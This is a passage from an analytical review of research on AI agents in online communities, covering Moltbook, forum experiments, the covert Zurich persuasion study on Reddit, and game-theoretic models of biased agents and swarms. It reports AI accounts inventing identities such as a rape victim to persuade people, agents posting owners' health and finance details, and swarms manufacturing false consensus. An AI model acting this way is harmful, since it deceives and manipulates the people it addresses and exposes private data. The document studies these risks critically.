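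Much of that difference depends on which posts are counted. Most of the Moltbook sample consisted of token commands, and excluding them raises its gossip rate to 5.8 per cent. Many of the PTT posts were about politicians and other celebrities, and without those its rate drops to 13.8 per cent. If celebrities are excluded on both sites, people gossiped six times as often as agents across all posts, and 2.6 times as often when token commands are also excluded. Agents gossiped mostly about other agents, and about a fifth of the time about their own owners, though the Moltbook sample contained only 37 gossiping posts.

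The replies differed more clearly. Somebody challenged the original judgement in 65 per cent of PTT threads but in only 21 per cent of Moltbook threads. PTT threads are longer, which gives people more chances to object, but the difference remained when the researchers accounted for length. The result for individual replies is less certain. After the researchers corrected for coding errors, a reply on PTT was between 1.0 and 2.4 times as likely to be a challenge as a reply on Moltbook, so there may be no difference at that level.

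Agents might object less because training makes models agreeable, or because Moltbook told them to "upvote generously". The subject matter could also explain some of the difference. When people on PTT gossiped about someone they knew, they nearly always talked about a partner, an ex or a love interest, while agents criticised each other's posts and often quoted them as evidence.

### Whether agents grow alike

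Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, expected agents in constant contact to start influencing each other, as people do. They found very little of this in data from Moltbook's first weeks. The average subject of a day's posts soon stabilized, but individual posts stayed as different from each other as before. Agents did not move towards what the community rewarded or towards the accounts they talked to, and no lasting leaders emerged. The researchers concluded that Moltbook had not become an echo chamber.

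Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026), in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, reached a gloomier conclusion from 13.5 million posts and comments up to 15 June. They turned each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured the distance between texts. Identical texts are at distance 0, and two unrelated posts by different Reddit users are about 0.89 apart. Posts by the same Reddit user in the same week were 0.79 apart on average, compared with 0.49 for posts by the same Moltbook agent. An agent's posts also grew more alike during its first month, with the average distance falling by about 0.013 a week.

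These results conflict less than they seem to. Lai's team followed the same agents over time, while the earlier study mainly compared the whole site from one day to the next. A site can stay varied while each member becomes more repetitive, as long as the members differ from one another. Lai's team also reported that agents grew more like each other, but this effect was much weaker, and only 45 per cent of the agents they tracked for at least four weeks became more like the others.

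The narrowing could come from the agents' notes, which fill up with topics they have already covered, or from their owners. One owner told the researchers that if you give an agent a task, "that eventually becomes all it's interested in doing". Another noticed that his agent, which wrote about affordable food, was "always responding to the same stuff", so he had it cover finance too. A third did not much care what his agent wrote as long as it gained karma and wasn't flagged as spam.

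Interventions like these seem to be common. Of 53 owners who answered a survey, 50 had changed their agent's setup, and about two-thirds did so at least weekly. The survey probably over-represents attentive owners, because it covered only agents that were more distinctive than most and fewer than one in five of the owners invited replied. Even so, it suggests that many agents that post on their own are frequently adjusted by their owners.

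### Agents and their owners

Luo and colleagues tested whether agents resemble their owners. They matched 10,659 agents with their owners' X accounts and compared the two on 43 features, such as how often each mentions crypto, how angry they sound and how long their sentences are. On 37 of these features, owners who scored higher tended to have agents that also scored higher.

Agents do resemble their owners in style, but only weakly. The strongest correlation, for the use of capital letters, was 0.17 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and the median was 0.07. Owners' ranks on capital letters account for about 3 per cent of the variation in their agents' ranks. The correlations are low partly because the researchers had at most ten tweets per owner. They note that earlier work found correlations of only 0.10 to 0.15 between the same person's style on two platforms.

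Owners who secretly wrote their agents' posts would produce the same pattern. To check for this, Luo's team removed the 2,142 agents with the most irregular timing, using the same cut-off of 1 as Ning Li. The link remained on 32 of the 37 features. This makes secret authorship a less likely explanation, but the check has the same weaknesses as the timing test, and an owner who writes posts for a script to publish on schedule would still pass it.

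The cause of the resemblance is harder to establish. The researchers think agents pick up their owners' habits through everyday use, partly because the link also appears in agents with no public description. But persona files are private, so an agent with a blank profile may still have detailed instructions. The researchers also say the owners' tweets came before the agents existed, which would rule out the agents influencing the tweets. This contradicts their own description of the data, because they collected each owner's latest tweets as of 7 February, and some owners had surely been tweeting about Moltbook by then.

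Over a third of the agents (34.6 per cent) had posted personal information about their owners, including their jobs, health and finances. Agents that more closely resembled their owners were slightly more likely to do this. These disclosures matter to owners whatever the cause, because an agent can publish someone's medical history without having a motive.

Several of these studies go beyond their evidence when they attribute motives to agents. One agent wrote that it wanted to be "the first agent to pay my own server bills", and Li, Ma and colleagues describe posts like this as part of a survival strategy. A public post can't establish such a motive, because the same words could come from the owner's instructions, the persona file or the model's training. Dube and colleagues found that nearly all the text one agent's model read before posting came from files and instructions that the site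 doesn't show.

Sometimes, however, the source of agents' wording is public. Before the shutdown, 17.2 per cent of Moltbook's content contained phrases such as "my human", which many readers found touching or sinister. Ning Li points out that the site's instruction file included the suggestion to "share something you helped your human with today". The file has a version number, so researchers could compare what agents wrote just before and after each change.

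## What experiments show when agents join human discussions

Researchers could see what agents posted on Moltbook, but seldom why. In an experiment, researchers can choose at random which discussions get an agent. Discussions with and without agents should then be alike on average in every other way, so a difference too large for chance must come from the agents. A test in November 2026 found that agents greatly reduced the number of people who got no reply but hardly changed how much people wrote. An earlier test on Reddit reported that AI comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human ones, but the researchers had not assigned the human comments at random.

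### Nine threads about Thanksgiving

Chakraborty, You and Banerjee (2026), in *AI-human hybrid conversations*, had 221 undergraduates at a US university discuss Thanksgiving memories over four days for extra credit on a marketing course. Three threads contained only people, three also had four generic agents each, and three also had four persona agents each. In the threads with agents, the software picked one agent at random after every two human comments and gave it a chance to respond. Only the persona agents had a character to play, each with an age group, a gender and a writing style drawn from real Reddit comments. The consent form warned everyone that AI agents might take part, but the forum did not identify which accounts were agents.

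Students had to post at least once. They could leave after six minutes and come back on later days.

| | People only | Generic agents | Persona agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 73 | 74 | 74 |
| Comments per student | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Students who posted a second time | 56% | 55% | 58% |
| Students who posted but got no reply | 63% | 27% | 21% |
| Replies to other students, per student | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
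| Similarity between students' posts | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| "Felt heard" (1 to 7) | 4.5 | 5.1 | 4.5 |

Far fewer students went unanswered, which is unsurprising because the agents' job was to reply. The more important result is that students posted about as much as they did without agents. With generic agents, they also replied to each other less, but the difference was only about nine replies in total.

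Students who got a reply within five minutes usually posted again, and Chakraborty and colleagues argue from this that fast replies keep people in a discussion. But only the AI threads had replies that fast, and the share of students who posted twice was about the same in all three groups. Students who were still around to see a quick reply might have posted again without one.

The agents may have had more effect on what students wrote about. The similarity score compares the meaning of posts, and a lower score indicates a wider range of ideas. People-only threads repeatedly discussed football and "Friendsgiving", while threads with agents also covered games, films and other holidays. However, each score describes a whole thread, so this result is based on nine threads, not 221 students. One early story about football can influence the topic of the next several posts. The averages alone can't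 show whether the three people-only threads were the three most repetitive. If they were, that would be fairly good evidence of an effect, because it would happen by chance only about once in 84 tries.

(Assignment wasn't strictly random either. The site sent each new student to the thread with the fewest people, which kept the groups equal and probably didn't favour any of them.)

The persona agents used "I" or "my" in 94 per cent of their posts, compared with 7 per cent for the generic agents. In a thread about holiday memories, this meant they were making memories up. Students replied less often to the persona agents' posts (24 per cent) than to those by the generic agents (31 per cent), which asked more questions.

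The same team had also used GPT-5.2 to continue 120 real Reddit threads without any people present. The agents were much less toxic than the original commenters but much more repetitive, with a similarity of 0.54 for generic agents and 0.46 for persona agents, compared with 0.23 for people and 0.32 for Moltbook threads. Given this repetitiveness, it is odd that the students' posts were more varied when agents were present. The agents' questions may have drawn students away from the obvious subjects.

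The choice of personas could also steer a discussion. When the researchers made 80 per cent of the agents in technology threads female, the discussion shifted towards usability, caregiving and unnoticed maintenance work. An operator could presumably steer it towards other topics by choosing different personas.

### The University of Zurich's covert test

On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They award a "delta" to any reply that changes their view. Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team from the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts there, 34 of them according to Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*. The team's own summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes the procedure:

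1. Software removed posts that required knowledge of events after 2023.
2. It assigned each remaining post at random to one of three methods. The generic method gave the models only the post. The personalised method added guesses about the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model made from up to 100 past posts and comments. The community method used a version of GPT-4o trained on comments that had earned deltas.
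3. The chosen method produced 16 replies, and a model picked the best in a knockout tournament.
4. A researcher checked the reply for harmful content, and the account posted it after a delay, typically about 15 minutes.

The first two methods used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, all long out of date by late 2026. A person read every comment before it was posted, so the accounts operated at the approved level of autonomy.

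| Method | Comments that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| Generic | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| Community | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Human baseline | 2.7% | 2–3% |

Random assignment makes the first three rows comparable with each other, but not with the fourth, the human baseline. That baseline covers direct replies by anyone on the forum, including people who quickly wrote a single sentence, whereas a typical AI comment was 226 words long and had been chosen over 15 alternatives.

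The team also excluded posts their authors later deleted, leaving 478 of 1,061. If the three groups were about equal in size, those 478 posts produced around 70 deltas. If the deleted posts produced none, the overall rate would be 6.6 per cent. The Decoder reports 137 deltas for 1,783 comments in total, or 7.7 per cent. Both rates are more than twice the human baseline but well below six times that baseline.

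Regular users are a fairer comparison. Among people who had posted at least 30 comments in a year, the generic method would have ranked in the 98th percentile and the personalised one in the 99th. Those people could choose which posts to answer, which should have helped them, so the models were probably persuasive by the forum's standards.

The personalised method, which profiled the posters, did 1.2 percentage points better than the generic one, but with about 160 posts in each group, the margin of error on that difference is roughly eight points either way. A randomised trial that Jaidka and Ahmed cite found that personal details increased a model's advantage over human debaters. The Zurich data are too imprecise to confirm or rule out that effect.

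The accounts also invented identities and experiences. Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model to label 1,532 of the comments and found that 42.9 per cent claimed an identity, such as a profession or a past trauma, and 64.7 per cent appealed to personal experience. The deltas therefore partly measure how persuasive invented testimony is, and an agent that disclosed it was software might earn fewer.

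A delta is also a public thank-you given soon after reading, and nobody checked whether the posters still held their new views a month later. But giving a delta is at least an action, unlike rating how effective a message seems. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that such ratings, another common measure, may overstate a message's real effect.

### Missing consent

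The forum's users learned of the experiment on 26 April 2025, when the moderators published *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (CMV Mod Team, 2025). The AI accounts had posed as a rape victim, an abuse counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The forum bans undisclosed AI, and the moderators said they would have refused permission.

A university ethics committee had reviewed the project and, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules in full. The advice wasn't binding, and the team broke the rules and told nobody, although the prompt for the profiling model included the claim that the users had "provided informed consent". The moderators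 add that the team switched from the values-based arguments in its original plan to personalised ones without consulting the committee again.

The researchers apologised for breaking the rules but argued that the subject's importance justified it and that disclosure would have made the study unworkable. The university initially gave the lead researcher a formal warning, but called the risks minimal and considered suppressing the results disproportionate. After the story spread, the team decided not to publish, and the ethics committee promised to review studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities.

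Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands. Its chief lawyer, Ben Lee, called the study "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". SWI swissinfo.ch reported that Zurich's data protection commissioner was also concerned about the profiling.

Outside researchers were just as critical. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the information scientist Casey Fiesler calls the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she has seen. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst says that study participants provide a service, so researchers have to inform them of the risks, even low ones.

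The Zurich team was right that warning people changes how they behave. Everyone in the Thanksgiving experiment knew that AI might be present, and most students in the people-only threads suspected it was. That is a reason to recruit volunteers who accept some deception, which the team never tried to do. The moderators overstated their case when they said the study showed nothing new. They preferred OpenAI's approach of testing persuasion on a downloaded copy of the forum, but researchers can't learn from it whether the original posters would have changed their minds.

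### Test platforms and simulated feeds

Researchers can avoid the consent problem by building their own platforms, but then they have to keep people participating. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (2026) uses data from a test network where bots ran influence campaigns on four topics. The bots learned by trial and error, so they resembled agents with a continuing goal more than the accounts in the Zurich experiment did. Of 225 people recruited in the United States, 86 actively took part, and only 32 did so every day. Those 32 may have been unusually interested in the topics or in the payment.

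Researchers can also replace the people with models. In *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026), one agent tries to change the beliefs of other agents, and the researchers track its influence through the network over repeated exposures. This method deceives nobody, but its results apply to human discussions only if models respond to persuasion as people do.

*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) gives reason to doubt that simulated users can stand in for people. In the study, 391 people gave their views on universal basic income, penalty shoot-outs or weight-loss drugs, read three messages from other participants and then gave their views again. Models did the same task in the role of each person, using that person's starting opinion, demographics and personality, but struggled to reproduce how people's views changed. A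 simulated feed may therefore help researchers find effects worth testing, but it can't replace experiments with people.

### Disclosure and trust

Schilke and Reimann (2025), cited by Chakraborty and colleagues, found that disclosing the use of AI can lower trust. But such a disclosure may cover only some help with wording, while an account that labels itself as an agent discloses much more. Readers might trust that account even less, or they might give it some credit for being open. Editors and organisations ignored agents looking for work, which is consistent with lower trust, but they may have taken the messages for spam.

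Some evidence points the other way. In *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, Walsh (2025) describes Stanford research suggesting that people who would tune out an argument from a human may find it more credible from an AI. Both results could be true, because people can accept an argument without trusting the speaker. A reader may see a human opponent as a member of the other party but an AI as nonpartisan, and so judge the AI's argument on its merits while still not trusting the AI with anything else.

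The Thanksgiving and Zurich experiments can't settle how an "AI" label affects people's responses, because neither labelled its agents. A direct test would present the same comments with or without the label, assigned at random, and measure trust, agreement and replies separately. Chakraborty and colleagues suggest testing disclosed agents in live threads next.

### Whether people notice

People who chat with an unannounced AI agent are bad at identifying it afterwards. Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, put 786 people into text chats in groups of three, where up to two members were AI agents. The groups ranked survival items, discussed an ethical dilemma or wrote something creative. Afterwards, participants labelled 32 per cent of their AI teammates as AI, and 28 per cent of their human ones,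 a difference small enough to be chance. Participants who knew more about AI were no better at telling the two apart.

The chats contained usable clues, and software could identify the agents from their conversational behaviour with high accuracy. People relied instead on signs such as quick or fluent replies, which had little to do with who was an agent. The agents' manner affected trust more than their identity did. On a seven-point scale, participants rated their trust in supportive agents at 5.6 and in argumentative ones at 4.9, while overall ratings for humans and agents differed by only a quarter of a point.

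Players in *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) did much better, with an accuracy of 72 per cent. They knew during the timed group discussions that they would have to identify the humans, and the agents' much longer messages made them easier to spot. Yan and colleagues deliberately gave participants no reason to be suspicious, so the two results may describe different situations. Ordinary social media users are usually in the same position as Yan and colleagues' participants. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) falls in between, with people who read whole threads failing to identify the human one 39 per cent of the time.

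A general suspicion that an AI is present doesn't help people much in detecting one. After the Thanksgiving discussions, 64 to 66 per cent of students in threads with an AI thought a participant was an AI, but so did 61 per cent of students in threads without one.

The Zurich team also noted that no r/changemyview user had ever raised the concern that AI wrote its comments, and took this as evidence that users hadn't noticed. But the moderators had to clarify in their announcement that Rule 3 didn't stop people from discussing the fake accounts, so users probably had reason to keep such suspicions to themselves. Reddit had also removed some of the accounts before the announcement for breaking its terms of service, so its systems may have detected something that users missed or didn't mention.

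### How a minority changes a convention

Other participants can easily outvote a single agent in a thread, but one owner can run a hundred agents. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024, published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli tested how a determined minority can affect a group made up entirely of language models.

In each round, two agents each picked a letter from a list. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its last few rounds and had no information about the wider group. Even so, groups of 24 agents settled on a single letter, within about 15 rounds per agent for three of the four models.

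The groups also developed preferences that their members didn't start with. When choosing between Q and M, a fresh copy of Llama 3.1 picked M 50.8 per cent of the time. By the third round, after various matches and mismatches, the figure was 56.3 per cent. Small differences in how the model reacted to each history repeatedly moved the group towards M.

Next the researchers started groups in full agreement on one letter and added agents that always played the other one. The share of these agents needed to flip the group was as low as 2 per cent for Llama 3 (one agent in a group of 48) and as high as 67 per cent for Llama 2 (16 out of 24). Earlier experiments with people had found a threshold of about 25 per cent.

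The 2 per cent figure applies to a group that had settled on the letter its model favoured less. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned their less favoured letter without any dissenters, so the lone dissenter in the 2 per cent case probably started a change that the model's bias then completed. Switching a group to the less favoured letter took more dissenters.

Agents also have no reason to prefer Q or M and earn points for giving in, while people arguing about abortion or immigration have strong reasons not to give in. The experiment is better evidence about places like Moltbook, where a fleet of agents running on one model could lead other agents on the same model to adopt a habit of wording or style. Ashery and colleagues list mixed groups of people and agents as a next step.

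### Long-term effects and adapted audiences

A randomized experiment shows how an agent affected a particular group over a particular period. The students in the Thanksgiving experiment met a few agents in visits of several minutes, on a subject that hardly anyone fights about. The experiment doesn't show whether agents would still draw out new topics after six months, or in a thread about gun control. People might come to enjoy the quick replies, or stop reading them.

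The agents in these experiments also had limited goals. Those in the Thanksgiving threads had no aim beyond the conversation, and the Zurich accounts usually posted one comment per discussion. An OpenClaw agent can keep notes on the people it meets and return to the same subject for weeks. It might be helpful for a month before it starts recommending its operator's product, and researchers running a four-day experiment would record it as helpful.

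Some harms also affect everybody at once. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether people on r/changemyview would still trust that they were talking to humans. The Zurich experiment couldn't have measured a loss of trust like this. If news of AI accounts made readers 10 per cent less willing to give anyone a delta, AI and human comments would both earn fewer, the ratio would stay the same, and the results would show no harm. Measuring that harm would require assigning whole communities at random, with their consent, and following them for months.

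People can also learn to spot AI agents. In *Detecting AI Impostors* (2026), middle school pupils played a live game against agents that imitated them. At first, some voted out classmates whose spelling and grammar were too good. With practice they found better clues. The agents kept bringing up hobbies the pupils had told them about, and they rarely accused anyone. But an operator could add a line to the prompt telling agents to accuse others more often, so a detection rate measured one year may not hold the next.

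## Whose goals an agent pursues, and what that does to its credibility

Readers who recognise an AI agent still have to decide how much to believe it. That depends partly on whose goals its posts serve, and people who run or study agents disagree about this. Some think the posts serve only the operator's goals. Others point to the model's training, the character it is playing, or the ideas it spreads.

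### Four views of an agent's goals

On the simplest view, an agent is a tool of its operator, who sets it up and can switch it off. Surprising behaviour doesn't refute this, because an operator who exposes strangers to unpredictable software has chosen to take that risk. Lazar noted in 2024 that law and ordinary morality already treat an agent as software that its deployer operates.

Moltbook provides some evidence that agents follow their instructions. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) used 41 archived snapshots to identify six changes to the site's instructions over 40 days. Agents ignored advice such as "stay on topic" until the site made it a step in the checklist they ran on each visit, and one redesign of that checklist halved the number of daily posts. New posting limits also worked at once, but this doesn't show obedience, because a site can enforce limits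 on any program. These instructions came from the site, so an obedient agent may be serving whoever edits the checklist instead of its operator. It would be strong evidence against the instrument view if an agent kept pursuing a goal after its operator had removed that goal from every file and told the agent to stop.

An instruction such as "raise money for charity" leaves open whether the agent will send hundreds of emails or fill in spreadsheets, and model families in the AI Village differed in roughly that way. People who stress dispositions conclude that training leaves tendencies that operators neither choose nor foresee. Lazar gives a reason to expect this. Developers shape a model by rewarding good answers, which works as long as the rewarded behaviour resembles the behaviour they want to control, but an agent acting in the world encounters situations that its training never covered.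 The models he wrote about are now two years old, but his argument applies to any agent whose training differs from its job. If a tendency disappeared in a fresh copy of the same model with empty notes and a new persona file, that would be evidence against training as its source.

The role-play view holds that an agent's goals belong to the character it is playing and disappear when the character changes. Language models learn by continuing human text, so on this view a persona file works like the opening of a story, and the model writes what the character would plausibly do next. A programmer who never stands down might publish an angry article after having work rejected, and a penniless freelancer might beg. Ayrey, who created Truth Terminal, told Agnew that developers train ChatGPT to "role play as a bumbling assistant", and that users are talking to a kind of mirror. Researchers could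 test this view by giving one model several incompatible characters, such as a salesman, a monk and a critic. If all of them steered readers towards the same outcome, a disposition in the model would be a better explanation than role-play.

Ayrey leans towards a stranger view, in which agency lies in the ideas and the audience that spreads them. "We don't have our memes," he told Agnew. "Our memes have us." People spread what a model writes, and their posts become training data for later models, so he would like to fill future datasets with trillions of tokens of hopeful writing. This view best fits events like the rise of GOAT, which no participant seems to have planned from start to finish. But a cold virus also spreads without anyone planning it, and calling that "agency" explains nothing further. Researchers could test the view by assigning the same slogans to many accounts at random.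 If success depended on an account's followers and budget and hardly at all on the slogan's wording, the ideas would be contributing little to their own spread.

More than one of these views can be true of the same agent. The instrument view best explains who can stop an agent, while training and character better explain what it does in situations its instructions don't cover. A reader can ask how far a post is biased away from the reader's interests without settling most of the dispute. Each of the four views identifies a possible source of that bias: the operator's financial interests, the model's habits, the persona file, or the crowd.

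### What a biased speaker can still tell a listener

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that take no money or effort to send and commit nobody to anything. In the best-known model, from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), a speaker knows something that a listener needs, but the two want different outcomes. The paper proves that the speaker will reveal only a range in which the truth lies, and that this range can be more informative when the two sides' interests are closer.

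Suppose an agent knows a token's quality, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. A reader wants to estimate that quality correctly. The agent's operator owns some of the token and wants the reader's estimate to be too high by an amount b. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the reader's estimate and the estimate that side wants.

An agent whose operator wants inflated ratings can't credibly give exact ones. If readers believed them, the agent would add b, the inflation its operator wants, to every rating. Readers who knew this would subtract b, the agent would add more, and the ratings would no longer be informative. Vague ratings can be credible because the agent can then exaggerate only by moving up a whole category, which may be more than its operator wants.

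With b at 0.1, the agent can use two ratings, "weak" for anything below 0.3 and "good" for anything above it. A reader who sees "weak" estimates the middle of that range, 0.15, and one who sees "good" estimates 0.65. If the true value is 0.2, the operator would like an estimate of 0.3. "Weak" leads to an estimate 0.15 too low and "good" to one 0.35 too high, so the agent honestly rates the token "weak". At a true value of 0.3, the operator wants 0.4 and both ratings miss by 0.25, which is why the boundary falls there.

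The same balance must hold at every boundary, so each range is 4b wider than the one below it. (The algebra is in Dean's 2017 lecture notes, *Cheap Talk*, which put the bias on the listener's side.) If the lowest of N ranges has width w, the widths add up to Nw + 2N(N−1)b, which must equal 1. Since w must be positive, N ratings are possible only if 2N(N−1)b is less than 1.

| Bias b | Most ratings possible | Ranges they stand for |
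|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5 | 0–0.04, 0.04–0.16, 0.16–0.36, 0.36–0.64, 0.64–1 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0–0.3, 0.3–1 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0–1, so the rating tells the reader nothing |

When an agent's stake, b, is 0.25 or more, a reader learns nothing from its ratings. Below that, its low ratings are more precise than its high ones. If an agent with a small stake gives a token the lowest rating, the reader can place the token's value within a twenty-fifth of the scale, but the highest rating covers more than a third.

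Even when communication is possible, it may not happen. Dean points out that the model always has another stable outcome, "babbling", in which the speaker sends random messages and the listener ignores them. If editors delete every pitch from an AI agent, operators gain nothing by making the pitches informative, and editors then have good reason to keep deleting them.

### Hidden bias

Readers seldom know an agent account's bias, b, because its operator can hold tokens in wallets that nobody has linked to the account. Morgan and Stocken (2003) studied this problem for financial analysts in *An Analysis of Stock Recommendations*. They found that any doubt about an analyst's incentives prevents the analyst from passing on everything they know. Under certain conditions, an analyst with no conflict of interest can credibly give bad news but never good news.

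Suppose half of all tokens are good, and half of all commentators give accurate verdicts while the other half praise everything. Praise should raise a reader's estimate of the chance that a token is good from 50 per cent to only 67 per cent. Criticism should lower it to zero, because only an accurate commentator would have written it. An honest agent's praise therefore loses value because of promoters it has no connection with. Criticism deserves the same discount when biased commentators profit from a falling price, as when an agent whose operator owns a rival token writes a harsh review.

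An agent's bias can also change more easily than a human analyst's. An operator can add a sentence to the persona file and remove it a few hours later, while readers still see the same account.

### Reputation and disposable accounts

Readers who follow an account for a long time can judge it by its record. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a speaker whose motives are uncertain and who earns trust by being consistently accurate. It also describes when the speaker benefits from exploiting that trust.

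Suppose an operator earns $100 a week because people trust its agent's account, and values the prospect of earning that indefinitely at $10,000. One lie would bring in $2,000. If the lie would end the income for good, the operator is better off keeping the agent honest. But if the operator can open a new account and regain the same trust in ten weeks, the lie costs about $1,000 in lost income and leaves the operator about $1,000 ahead.

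Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, add that a better reputation gives an agent more to steal, because clients entrust it with more money. In their main numerical example, an agent earns fees of 6 per cent of the money it handles each period and could take 70 per cent by cheating. If it values income one period later at 90 per cent of income now, the endless stream of fees is worth 60 per cent of the money (0.06 ÷ 0.1). That is less than the 70 per cent, so when reputations change slowly, a better reputation makes cheating more tempting. At 95 per cent, the fees are worth 120 per cent, and a better reputation makes the agent safer to deal with. Markets can also require a deposit that an agent forfeits if it cheats. This generally makes cheating profitable in fewer situations, but in the model it also lowers the quality of service that honest agents choose to provide.

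Free new identities are an old problem on the internet. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) describes a game in which players meet at random and either cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators get 1 point each. Someone who cheats a cooperator gets 2, and the cooperator loses 1. With permanent names, everyone can cooperate, because the next partner punishes anyone who cheated in the previous round. If new names are free, a player can cheat, return as a newcomer and cheat again. Feldman and Chuang call this "whitewashing" in *The Evolution of Cooperation under Cheap Pseudonyms*.

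Cooperation can survive if established players treat newcomers badly for a while, so that anyone who starts over under a new name is penalized. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large group whose members occasionally make mistakes, no other stable arrangement achieves much more cooperation. However, honest newcomers are treated badly too. Entry fees would let established players trust newcomers, but would exclude some people with little to gain from joining. Friedman and Resnick also proposed certificates that guarantee each person only one identity per community without revealing who they are. For AI agents, such a certificate would have to belong to the operator, since one person can run any number of agents.

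Reputation is less reliable for agents, even when an account keeps the same name, because the account's behaviour depends on a model, a set of files and an operator, and any of these can change. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) lists swapping an agent's model among the main threats to agent identity, along with one party controlling swarms of valid identities and owners denying responsibility. MJ Rathbun's operator, for instance, switched between models from several providers, so the account's coding record combined the work of different models.

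If an operator runs 50 accounts from the same files and one of them lies, readers can judge the other 49 by that lie only if they know the accounts are connected. The model's developer does have a lasting reputation to protect, and it can get the blame for agents it doesn't run, as Anthropic did over the email to Rob Pike.

Public ratings don't yet solve this. ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for registries that record agents' identities and feedback about them. Its registries have been running on the Ethereum blockchain since January 2026. *AgentValve* (2026) reports that Xiong and colleagues found that feedback in these registries rarely came with evidence that the reviewer had dealt with the agent, and that manipulating a score cost very little.

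Copying could also make agents easier to check than people. An operator could publish an agent's files and model version. Anyone could then run a copy a thousand times and count how often it misled readers. Readers would still need proof that the live account ran the same files.

### False consensus and AI swarms

People also judge a claim by how many others repeat it. If each independent post supporting a claim raises the odds that it is true by a factor of 1.5, ten posts raise them by a factor of about 58. But if all ten come from one operator repeating one piece of information, together they should raise the odds by a factor of only 1.5.

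Accounts can also be partly independent. If n accounts each estimate something and every pair has errors with correlation r, their average is as accurate as that of n/(1+(n−1)r) independent estimates. With 88 accounts, the average number registered per owner in Moltbook's first week, the formula gives:

| Correlation between errors | Effective number of voices |
|---|---|
| 0 | 88 |
| 0.1 | 9.1 |
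| 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1 |

With an illustrative error correlation (r) of 0.5, ten thousand accounts would count as only about two independent ones, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r. Agents with different owners can also have correlated errors if they run on the same model or read the same feed, so a false consensus can form without anyone organising it.

Consulting more speakers can even leave a listener worse off. In *The (Human) Sampler's Curses*, Thordal-Le Quement models a listener who pays to consult experts one at a time without knowing which are biased. Biased experts imitate unbiased ones so that the listener will stop asking, which makes each answer less informative. AI agents make consulting very cheap, and this loss of information means that cheaper consulting can hurt the listener.

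*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026), an article in *Science*, applies the concern about independence to politics. It defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying what they write, adapt to reactions, need little supervision and can work across platforms. People partly follow what those around them seem to think, so a swarm that joined many communities could create a "synthetic consensus". The swarm would also damage the "wisdom of crowds", the tendency of averaged judgements to be more accurate than those of experts, which depends on people judging independently. *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy*, by Marcus, Schroeder and Kunst, compares earlier botnets to a megaphone and a swarm to a coordinated social organism.

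The article also describes swarms harassing people until they leave public life, and "LLM grooming", which means flooding the web with text so that future models will learn from it. Its example is Pravda, a pro-Kremlin network that duplicates articles across hundreds of websites with few human visitors. Ayrey's plan for hopeful training data uses the same method, but Pravda's purpose is hostile.

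The best reason for doubt is that publishing more doesn't guarantee an audience. Schroeder and colleagues themselves cite the Russian operation on Twitter in 2016, where 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the content and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They reply that human staff made the operation slow and expensive, and that it also aimed to spread distrust. AI would remove the staffing problem, but a swarm would still have to attract people who weren't already looking for its message. The evidence on whether AI agents can do this is mixed. GPT-5.4's openly AI-run account on X attracted almost nobody, while the University of Zurich's covert accounts persuaded posters on Reddit.

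A swarm also has to sound like many different people, but agents that talk among themselves tend to repeat each other, and their shared goal gives investigators a pattern to look for. An operator can reduce the repetition by using different personas and models. Because Schroeder and colleagues expect attackers to keep adapting to detectors, they aim to make swarms more expensive and more likely to be caught, and don't expect to stop them all.

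Warnings about swarms can also make people distrust real opponents, as 4chan's users did even after Yannic Kilcher had withdrawn his bots. The article accepts that exposing manipulation can cause as much confusion as the manipulation itself. It calls its predicted harms "conditional claims" and notes that people may respond by moving to smaller communities or relying more on trustworthy news outlets. It argues convincingly about what a swarm could do, but its real cases are deepfakes, fabricated news outlets and Pravda, none of which it presents as a swarm in the full sense.

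### Where the models' assumptions fail

In the cheap talk model, the speaker knows the truth, but language models often don't. Some of the Village agents that promoted the benefits web page had no information beyond other agents' exaggerated summaries, so a reader who corrected perfectly for their bias would still have learned little.

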